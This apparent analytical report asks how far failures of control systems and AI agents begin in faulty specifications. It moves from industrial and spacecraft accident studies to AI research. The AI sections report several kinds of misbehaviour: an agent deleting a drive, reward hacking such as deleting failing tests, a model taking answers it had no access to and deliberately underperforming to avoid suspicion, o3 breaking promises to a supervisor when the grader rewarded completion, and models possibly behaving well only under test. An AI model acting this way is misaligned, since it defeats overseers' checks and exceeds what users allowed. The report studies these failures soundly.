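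Finally, the damage agents do is harder to undo. In principle, a chatbot's false statement can usually be corrected, but an agent may destroy what is needed to correct its mistake. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's stored files when it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

These differences in severity depend on what the agent can access as well as how long it runs alone. An agent without access to the backups could not have deleted them, however long it ran.

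### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that autonomy should have an upper limit, because the risks to people grow as they cede more control to a system. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people recognised the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

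The incident record supports this argument on severity, because the longer an agent runs without a person, the more time it has to do something irreversible. The record provides no evidence that agents make more mistakes as people give up control. The argument is strongest for agents that have both wide autonomy and wide authority.

One argument for delegating more is that people who must approve every action can start doing so without thinking. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of which are wrong. A person who has to approve all 500 gets tired and catches only three of the errors. If the same person checks just the 50 actions most likely to cause harm, and these include six of the errors, careful checking might catch five. The agent then takes 90% of its actions without approval, but five errors a day get through instead of seven, and those errors are probably less serious.

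This reply works only if someone can tell dangerous actions from routine ones beforehand, and it supports selective delegation more than full autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

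### Accidents or a steady wrong goal

Debates about catastrophic risk often concern whether a very capable AI system would fail erratically or steadily pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of such a goal, because errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

The LessWrong critic replied with an extreme case. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by this measure but hardly ever make a mistake. The critic asked why anyone should be reassured that such a model won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because the model's departures from its intended goal would not be consistent across copies or over time.

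Consistency does matter when many copies run at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each face the same dangerous choice. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of choosing wrongly, about ten will, and there is practically no chance that even 100 will. If they all share one disposition that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, usually none will choose wrongly, but occasionally all 10,000 will. The expected number of bad choices is ten in both cases, but only the shared disposition creates a real chance that all the copies fail together. Sohl-Dickstein is therefore right to prefer erratic errors when the error rate is the same.

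The experiments are much weaker evidence about which kind of failure to expect, because they measure error against a target that the researchers regarded as correct. A model trained towards the wrong target could pursue it perfectly and show no error by that target's standard. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful mistake in the target. They worry that where a training objective is badly specified, such mistakes would become the main source of error as models improve and other sources shrink. They therefore want more research on reward hacking and on how people specify goals in training.

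The behaviour that Jha and colleagues observed doesn't fit either category well. The agents were pursuing the user's goal, not a wrong one, and their actions weren't random, since each step was a sensible way to get the job done if one ignored the boundaries. They crossed some boundary fairly predictably, though which one varied from run to run. The behaviour can therefore count as erratic or steady, depending on how finely one describes it. A more capable agent with wider access could do much greater harm in the same way.

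None of these studies can rule out that a model is deliberately behaving well during tests. According to the critique, Hägele and colleagues largely assume this possibility away. Such a model would answer the test questions correctly and consistently, so it would add nothing to the bias or the variance.

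## How many control-system failures begin in the specification?

Unlike most researchers who test AI models, investigators of industrial accidents can't assume that the specification was correct. The most cited count of accidents that began with a faulty one comes from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that tells machinery when to start, move and stop. HSE gave each incident one primary cause, according to the phase of the system's life in which the mistake arose. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the shares, which correspond to these numbers of incidents:

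| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Commissioning means bringing equipment into service and checking that it works. In 22 of the 34 incidents, the primary cause was therefore in place before normal use began.

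Every phase in the table is something people do, and there is no category for a part that wears out. The scheme therefore attributes all 34 incidents to people regardless of the facts of each case, although it can still show at what stage people made mistakes.

HSE says the booklet's main purpose is to raise awareness of technical causes, using preventable incidents. The booklet describes 12 cases in full, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, an acid spill and a drilling rig that listed, and the other 22 in summary. A collection like this leaves out failures that did no harm and probably includes too few that offer no clear lesson.

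Even with a random sample of 34 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true specification share would run from about 29% to 61%. The booklet warns that its results have low statistical significance. Specification was the most common starting point in this set, with more than twice as many incidents as any other phase, but the results can't establish whether its share among control-system failures in general is nearer 44% or 35%.

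The analysis also dates from 1995. HSE kept it unchanged in the 2003 edition, with the original 34 incidents, because it considered the findings still valid despite substantial advances in technology. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) had described plans for a successor with more incidents. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls the booklet one of the most cited publications on functional safety, meaning safety that depends on control systems working correctly.

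### Errors in spacecraft software

Spacecraft provide more detailed evidence, because their engineers record software errors carefully. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes before launch, and classed 209 of them as safety-related. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the human error likely.

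At the first step, about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) involved software that had the right function but carried it out wrongly. An analyst who stopped there would mostly record programming faults. At the second step, these faults arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. At the third, the most common explanation was that nobody had identified the requirement. Errors that were not safety-related more often came from the design phase, so the specification seems to matter most for the errors that could do most harm. However, all of these errors went undetected until late in testing, and earlier checks may have removed many simpler ones.

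Leveson claims in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. Of the five accidents in the paper, the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 fits this claim best. Engineers knew that the touchdown sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. Most likely, the software registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, in which case the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

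Other cases are harder to attribute to the specification. A Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant and no check caught it. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, and accounts of the error differ. The official report appeared to blame programmers for ignoring the interface specification, a journalist wrote that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had never specified the units, and the developers said they had replaced an old equation without noticing the conversion factor inside it. Depending on the account, the cause was a programming fault, a specification fault or a mistake in reusing software. Leveson draws on a wider knowledge of accidents, but gives no count to support "almost all".

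Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. NASA teams judged that extra code could have averted 40% of the incidents and that only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense. Missing code often reflects a missing requirement, but Prokop hesitates to equate the two because real requirements are rarely so detailed. One 2007 incident involved F-22 fighters crossing the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error.

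The failure of the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996 shows how much the count of specification failures depends on the rules for classifying them. The rocket's navigation software came from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The value exceeded 32,767, the most that the program's 16-bit variable could hold. The main and backup computers both shut down, as their designers had intended for a hardware fault, and the rocket broke up. Prokop classifies this as a programming error with no missing code. Leveson points out that the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the requirements, which makes it a specification fault.

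Some requirements are missing because nobody yet knows they are needed. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at software changes that followed in-flight anomalies on seven spacecraft. Engineers rarely corrected an existing requirement. More often, they added a new one to handle a rare event or compensate for failing hardware.

### Bugs, recalls and deaths

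Some studies of ordinary bug reports attribute a smaller share to specification. Johnson and Holloway compare two of them in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*. Otto Vinter traced 24% of more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded-systems projects to requirements, while Boris Beizer traced only 8% of more than 16,000 from US government projects. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the government was so much better at writing requirements, and point instead to the categories each study used. Vinter had nine broad ones and Beizer had several dozen, which gave an analyst more places to put a bug that was hard to classify.

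Misunderstandings, typically disagreements about how to read a requirement, made up 48% of the requirements bugs in Vinter's study. If an analyst blamed those on the reader instead of the document, the share of bugs attributed to requirements would fall from 24% to about 12%.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, of which 242 (7.7%) were due to software. In 192 of these (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the device first went into production and distribution. HSE's figure for later changes is only 20%. Neither figure shows whether the changes were wrongly specified or badly coded. If all of HSE's seven failures from later changes began with a bad requirement, its specification share would be 65% instead of 44%.

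MacKenzie's (1994) *Computer-related accidental death* sorts the roughly 1,100 such deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992 by cause. Problems in the interaction between people and computers accounted for more than 90% of them, physical causes for about 4% and software errors for about 3%. Of the 30 or so people killed by software errors, 28 died in a single attack in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because a rounding error had grown while the system ran. MacKenzie's categories do not correspond to HSE's. A display that misleads its operator, for example, counts as an interaction problem, but the fault may well have begun in the specification.

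### Software proved correct

Specification faults are likely to make up a larger share of accidents than of bugs, because engineers derive most of their tests from the specification, and such tests catch departures from it much better than mistakes in it. Suppose a new program has 70 coding errors and 30 specification faults, and testing removes 90% of the coding errors but only 20% of the specification faults. Seven coding errors and 24 specification faults remain. Testing has reduced both kinds of fault but raised the specification share from 30% to 77%, so a high share can be a sign of good testing.

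Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. If a sound proof covered the whole program, any remaining faults would be in the specification or in something outside the program.

Proofs about real software don't cover everything. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified research systems in which several computers coordinate over a network. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results. None was in the coordination protocols. Three were in the specifications, two in the verification tools, and 11 in the unverified code that connected the proved program to the operating system and the network.

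The proofs relied on the false assumption that this connecting code worked. If such an assumption counts as part of the specification, 14 of the 16 bugs were specification faults or closely related to them; otherwise, only three were. The narrower reading seems fairer, because the connecting code contained ordinary mistakes that a proof could have caught if anyone had attempted one. Lutz had also found that interfaces were a major source of safety-related errors, mostly because of poor communication between teams. The study does not show how often verified systems fail, because the researchers looked for bugs and did not measure failures in use.

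### Four ways to code the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a marked crossing. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 reports and other documents on the crash, including the NTSB's.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time, it lost the movement history needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency. A function meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed any emergency response for one second, during which the car travelled about 17 metres. An alarm then sounded, but the car did not brake hard because Uber relied on the operator to respond to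 imminent collisions. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear if she had walked another 64 centimetres, which takes about half a second.

The same findings support at least four codes, each with its own remedy:

| Code | Supporting finding | Remedy it suggests |
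|---|---|---|
| Specification | The software had no goal to assign to a jaywalking pedestrian, and Uber did not require it to brake when a crash was imminent | Require the car to handle both |
| Design | Reclassifying an object made its movement history unavailable | Keep the history |
| Operator | The operator looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving | Improve operators' attention |
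| Organisation | Uber had no safety management system, had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and did not routinely check their attention | Restore the second operator and monitor both |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and linked both to a weak safety culture. A database that allows only one cause per accident would probably record operator error and omit the contributing factors.

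The evidence for the specification code is also strong. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom they met regularly during testing, so the company knew about the hazard that its software could not handle properly. It relied on the operator to make up for this, much as Boeing relied on pilots in the 737 MAX. But the crash also involved a deployment fault, since Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The unstable classification looks more like a behaviour fault, because no sensible specification would have required it.

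### Where to stop looking

Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the "root cause" of an accident depends on where the investigator stops looking, because a chain of causes has no natural beginning. An investigator who wants to assign blame often stops after finding a suitable person.

Leveson's example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart labelled R, and typed R into the navigation computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that all fit these events. They include the pilot's failure to check the new course, the inconsistent labels on the chart and in the computer, the airline's failure to warn its crews about duplicate labels, and the lack of an international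 standard for navigation databases.

Tracing an accident's causes further back tends to shift attention from operators to managers. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, which killed at least 2,000 people, the Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the worker washing the pipes was not responsible for inserting the safety disk that would have kept water out of the tank. The company had abolished the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. To save money, managers had also switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, so they had raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C. Leveson concludes that some other small error would have caused an accident if the pipe cleaning had not.

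Hindsight also leads people to blame the specification. Johnson and Holloway observe that people assume engineers would have fixed a problem if they had known about it, and conclude that the engineers must have failed to capture the requirement. They criticise the claim that 90% of accidents are due to requirements failures. They quote a report on Ariane 5 that contains a version of this claim and credits it to a JPL study that "has become folklore". None of the counts above supports a figure that high.

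Johnson and Holloway describe an airliner whose right engine shut down soon after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, and the engine would stop only if both failed. One had a memory error, which an analyst could blame on requirements that did not allow for it, and the other had cracked solder joints. The manufacturer changed the software and offered a modification to relieve stress on the joints, while the regulator and the airline stepped up checks of fault codes. None of these remedies directly addressed how engineers wrote requirements.

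These objections rule out applying the 44% figure to control systems in general, but a rough count can still help people decide where to look for problems. Bowell and colleagues write that HSE wanted its larger study partly to set inspection priorities and justify its use of resources. They accepted that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both be right. The rough order of the phases matters more than their exact shares when choosing what to inspect. Even if analysts moved seven of HSE's 15 specification incidents to other phases, the remaining eight would be nearly a quarter of the total. That would still justify attention to specification, especially since Lutz found the same weakness in a different industry with a different method.

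A list that gives each accident one primary cause is less useful for choosing a remedy. Most accidents happen only when several things go wrong, and correcting any one of them may be enough to prevent the accident. In Tempe, earlier braking or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg, so both remedies could count as preventing the same death. The shares of accidents that different remedies could prevent may therefore add up to more than 100%. The quickest remedy may also lie outside the phase where the fault began. Uber could have put a second operator back in each car long before it had software that could reliably predict where a jaywalker would go.

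## Can a sound specification still produce a machine that misbehaves?

When people write a program's rules, accident investigators can usually compare what the program did with what somebody asked for. A trained machine has no written rules. People give it an objective and examples, and a training procedure searches for a rule that does well on them. That rule may fit every example and still differ from the one people had in mind.

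Companies use reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a set of automatic tests or another model. Suppose a coding model fixes a bug in one attempt and, in another, deletes the test that exposed it. If the grader only counts failing tests, both attempts get full marks, and because training depends only on the scores, it encourages both equally.

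One useful way to classify a trained machine's failure is to check how the stated objective would have scored the behaviour in the situation where it went wrong. If the behaviour would have scored well, or the objective didn't cover the situation, the failure is a specification fault. If the behaviour would have scored badly, the objective was adequate and the machine departed from it, which is a behaviour fault.

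### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, a machine satisfies its stated objective but defeats the purpose of that objective. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered this problem while training Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model to audit other models. Developers increasingly rely on such auditors to check models for unwanted behaviour before release.

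Rosu and Wang first tried two simple rewards. One depended on how concerning the audited model's behaviour appeared, and the other was a yes-or-no reward for audits of models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Such rewards can give a high score to a false alarm as well as to a thorough audit, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

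The researchers then changed the reward so that a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. In the best version, half of the training cases had nothing to find. Without any such cases, the auditor raised too many false alarms. The retrained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the objective and the cases largely corrected the behaviour, so the fault was fairly clearly in the specification.

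Other cases involve more than one class of fault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader that rewards copied answers has a specification fault. The model's breach of an access rule was a behaviour fault, and if people had left the answers within easy reach, that was a deployment fault.

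### Underspecification

Many rules often fit the training examples equally well, a condition known as underspecification. Suppose engineers train a press guard's controller from examples instead of programming it. Its three on/off inputs combine in eight ways, and in each case it can either stop the press or let it run, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the examples cover six of the eight combinations, four rules fit every example but differ on the other two combinations.

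The number of candidate rules grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 combinations, so a million different examples still leave 48,576 uncovered, and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules fit every example. Which one training produces depends on the procedure's built-in biases and partly on chance. Those biases often help, since a simple rule that fits a million examples will usually work on similar new cases too.

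A sound specification doesn't always prevent misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe a system from 2018 that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. If one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another, knowing where an image was taken helps predict the diagnosis in the training data, but it may be useless at a third hospital.

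Chance played a much larger part in Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself or moral dilemmas, and after each answer it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria from Zhong. All 60 training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Each run used one of two wordings to ask the model for a reward. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one took on the persona of a loyal party member, another produced hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to declare its own answer worth "a full Band 10/10".

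Zhong describes this as a toy project. It exaggerates the role of chance, because each model's training objective changed along with its ratings, so small early differences could grow. A fixed grader would probably have produced more similar models. The specification was at fault, because nobody had defined a good answer.

By the test above, the X-ray system, by contrast, had a behaviour fault. Its objective was a correct diagnosis, and relying on recognising the hospital would score badly on images where the hospital didn't match the diagnosis.

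### Goal misgeneralisation

In 2022, two research groups, Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, described a video-game agent that is now the standard example of learning a wrong goal from a correct objective. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end. It could still get through the level, but it had learned to head for the end instead of the coin.

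This is goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the stated objective was correct in both the old and new levels, and the agent scored badly on it. The fault is therefore in the agent's behaviour, although the lack of variety in the training levels contributed to it. Goal misgeneralisation can also be more harmful than a loss of skill, because an agent that can't play the game gets stuck at the first obstacle, while one that plays well can get much further in pursuing the wrong goal.

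Developers could discourage the wrong goal by moving the coin in some training levels, because running to the end would then earn less. This remedy requires training cases where the two goals lead to different scores.

### Models that side with their grader

Some goals are much harder to separate in this way. A model that always does what its grader rewards will get high scores on every training task, and so will a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call the first kind of model a reward-seeker and define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

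To measure this, the researchers changed a model's beliefs and observed what it did. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might recognise the test if a prompt stated the grader's preferences, and act accordingly.

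Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Both versions had to promise a supervisor that they wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
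|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Comparing odds avoids the problem that a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. The odds of breaking the promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it. Reversing the preferences multiplied those odds by:

early version: (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 2

late version: (0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

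The late version broke its promise about as often when given documents stating that leadership demanded honesty as it did with no documents. It became far more honest only when the grader rewarded honesty, and then it kept its promise more often than the early version. A safety test that the model treated as grading honesty could therefore have made the late version look safer than the early one.

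A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested whether o3 would side with the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law when they conflicted over trivial coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was smaller and less consistent on some evaluations.

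Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it found that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already done so. The increase in o3's tendency to favour its grader during training is therefore better established than the strength of that tendency in any single version.

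Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that others had trained to reward-hack and measured how much the grader's supposed preference shifted one coding habit. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking.

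One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training is. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them involve one kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can earn rewards in every attempt. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit is useful in only 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

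Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread during training have been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want to test them with measurements.

The argument about varied training doesn't by itself explain why a model would seek reward instead of doing what its developers intend, because both strategies work across many tasks. They earn the same score except where the grader is wrong, and in those cases seeking reward scores higher. Varied training with an accurate grader might therefore be much less dangerous than varied training with an inaccurate one. But developers who add variety to prevent a mistake like the coin-seeking agent's may also make reward-seeking more likely.

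### Is the specification always at fault?

One could argue that all of these failures are specification faults. People choose the training objective and the examples, which together specify what the machine should do. Training finds a rule that performs well on them. If that rule later causes harm, the objective and examples did not rule it out, so the specification was incomplete. The cases of the auditor and the video-game agent support this view, since people could improve the behaviour of both by changing what they supplied.

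If a specification were adequate only when it excluded every wrong rule, no machine that reasons could have an adequate one. Only examples covering every possible input would exclude every wrong rule, and a machine whose makers had fixed its response to every input would be an automatic machine. Every failure would therefore count as a specification fault, much as Samuel's argument about causes traces every malfunction to some human choice.

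The argument also can't account for differences between machines with the same specification. Suppose two training runs use the same objective and examples, but by chance one agent learns to seek the coin and the other learns to seek the end of the level. The specification permitted both outcomes, but it can't explain why only one agent failed.

Højmark and colleagues warn that adding training cases may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well on the new cases too. Developers might instead need to inspect the model's internal workings or limit what it can do, neither of which involves rewriting the objective.

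It is more useful to separate the objective from the training conditions. The coin-seeking agent's objective was correct, so its failure was a behaviour fault. The unvaried levels were a deployment fault because people had trained and tested the agent in unsuitable surroundings. The classification of the broken promise depends on which statement has authority. If leadership clearly demands honesty, breaking the promise is a behaviour fault. If the developers also built a grader that rewards completion by any means, they gave the model contradictory instructions, which is a specification fault.

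### Contradictions in written specifications

Some developers also write long documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts and gaps in these documents. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph that says, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

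The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

Disagreement between companies may only mean that they want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the specification OpenAI had published for them. Three language models, including one of the five being tested, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. In the results below, an answer fails if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

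| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | Some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages. The specification also gives too little guidance about which answer is best when the models' answers differ greatly but all comply.

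In the largest group, some models complied and others didn't. Because at least one answer was acceptable, the failures look more like faults in the models' behaviour, unless the judges misread the specification or its wording was ambiguous. Disagreement is a good way to find passages that need work, but most of these cases don't establish that the text contradicts itself.

The judges also disagreed among themselves. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 48% expected by chance, a figure inferred from the study's measure of agreement. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Either an ambiguous specification or mistakes by the judges could explain much of that gap. Because the researchers wrote the requests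 to force hard choices, these percentages don't measure how often specifications fail in ordinary use.

### Can machines repair specifications?

AI agents are now very good at carrying out a clear specification. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software issues, the best success rate reached 97% in September 2026. The test's makers had removed issues with unclear descriptions, so the result doesn't show whether agents can tell when a specification is wrong.

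In *SLR-Eval*, Hamblin, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find flaws in design proposals and suggest changes. They used 58 proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Python. Each agent received the original proposal, the project's code and the project's earlier proposals. The researchers compared the agents' answers with the points the project's own experts had raised when they reviewed the proposal.

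One proposal was meant to prevent deadlocks in Kubernetes, which assigns computing jobs to machines. Suppose two jobs each need four processors at once and only four are free. If the scheduler reserves two processors for each job until the rest become available, both jobs wait forever. The proposal still assigned processors one at a time, so an agent that implemented it perfectly would have reproduced the problem.

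The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1. Every agent missed the same 35.6% of the experts' points. The agents had more trouble finding omissions than ambiguities or contradictions in the text. Omissions made up 58% of the flaws, and the agents identified only 22.8% of them on average. In a set of 100 flaws with the same mix, an average agent would miss about 45 omissions.

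Finding a flaw was also easier than correcting it. When agents identified a flaw, they matched only 47% of the changes the experts agreed on for it, and even Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60%.

These scores may understate what agents can contribute. A perfect score means matching the combined judgment of everyone involved in a review, 15 people on average, and *SLR-Eval* doesn't report how one expert working alone would score. An agent also gets no credit for a valid objection that the experts missed. The scores could also be too high, because the reviews are public and some models may have seen them during training.

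The agents' weakness at finding omissions matters because missing requirements contributed to several of the spacecraft failures and to the Tempe crash. An agent can find a conflict by comparing two sentences in a proposal, but to find a missing requirement it has to know what the system will encounter and what its users need. Some of that information may not be in the proposal or the code. Engineers often record it in a project's earlier proposals and discussions, but the agents in the study used only 6% to 16% of their tool calls to consult these, compared with 36% to 65% to read code.

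## How many AI agent failures trace back to people?

Researchers have counted AI agents' failures by cause in test runs, bug reports and public incidents. Each group chose its own categories, and none of the main counts separates faults in specification, deployment and behaviour. The rules behind some headline percentages can put a disobedient agent in the same category as a badly instructed one, so those percentages don't reliably measure the share of failures caused by people, though they appear to.

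### Failures in test runs

In a multi-agent system, several copies of a language model take different roles, such as programmer and tester, and work on a task together. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems like this and sorted their failures into a scheme of 14 types, called MAST. Human experts worked out the types by reading records of test runs, and a language model then labelled a larger set of runs. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and a single run can contain several failures.

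The largest group, with 44.2% of failures, is "system design issues". An earlier version of the paper called it "specification issues". Both names suggest that people were at fault, but the types in the group suggest otherwise:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
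| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% |

The two kinds of disobedience make up 30% of the group. According to Pan and colleagues, an agent may disobey because of the system's design, a poor prompt or the limits of the model. They asked one system to build the word game Wordle, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. It did so again after they explicitly ruled out a fixed list. By then the instruction was adequate, so this was a behaviour fault. Repeating a finished step is also hard to blame on the instructions. Failing to ask for clarification, which often means an instruction was unclear, belongs to a different group.

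The 44% is therefore not the share of failures that began in the specification. It matches HSE's 44% only by coincidence, because HSE grouped accidents by the stage at which people made the mistake.

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents 50 tasks, all based on real Python projects. Each task was to build a complete program from a written list of requirements. A language model drafted each list, and people checked and revised it. The best arrangement of agents met 53.5% of the requirements.

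About half of the unmet requirements were missing from the program, either entirely (32.4%) or in part (18.1%). The agents had built another 34.1% in full but incorrectly, and the remaining 15.3% failed because of a fault elsewhere in the program. The agents were also poor at checking their own work. Their programs passed 93% of the agents' own tests but only 60% of tests adapted from the original projects.

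Missing requirements were also common in the spacecraft failures, but those were missing from the document, whereas here the program left out a requirement that the document included. Classifying both under "requirements" would combine a specification fault with a behaviour fault.

One arrangement in the study added a design agent, which turned the requirements into a plan before another agent wrote the code. With the same model, the share of requirements met fell from 53.5% to 32.8%. Zeng and colleagues think the coding agent followed the plan's mistakes, even though it could also read the original requirements. If so, another agent wrote the faulty specification. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably meet more of the requirements. But agents now often write instructions for other agents, so a specification fault doesn't always begin with a person.

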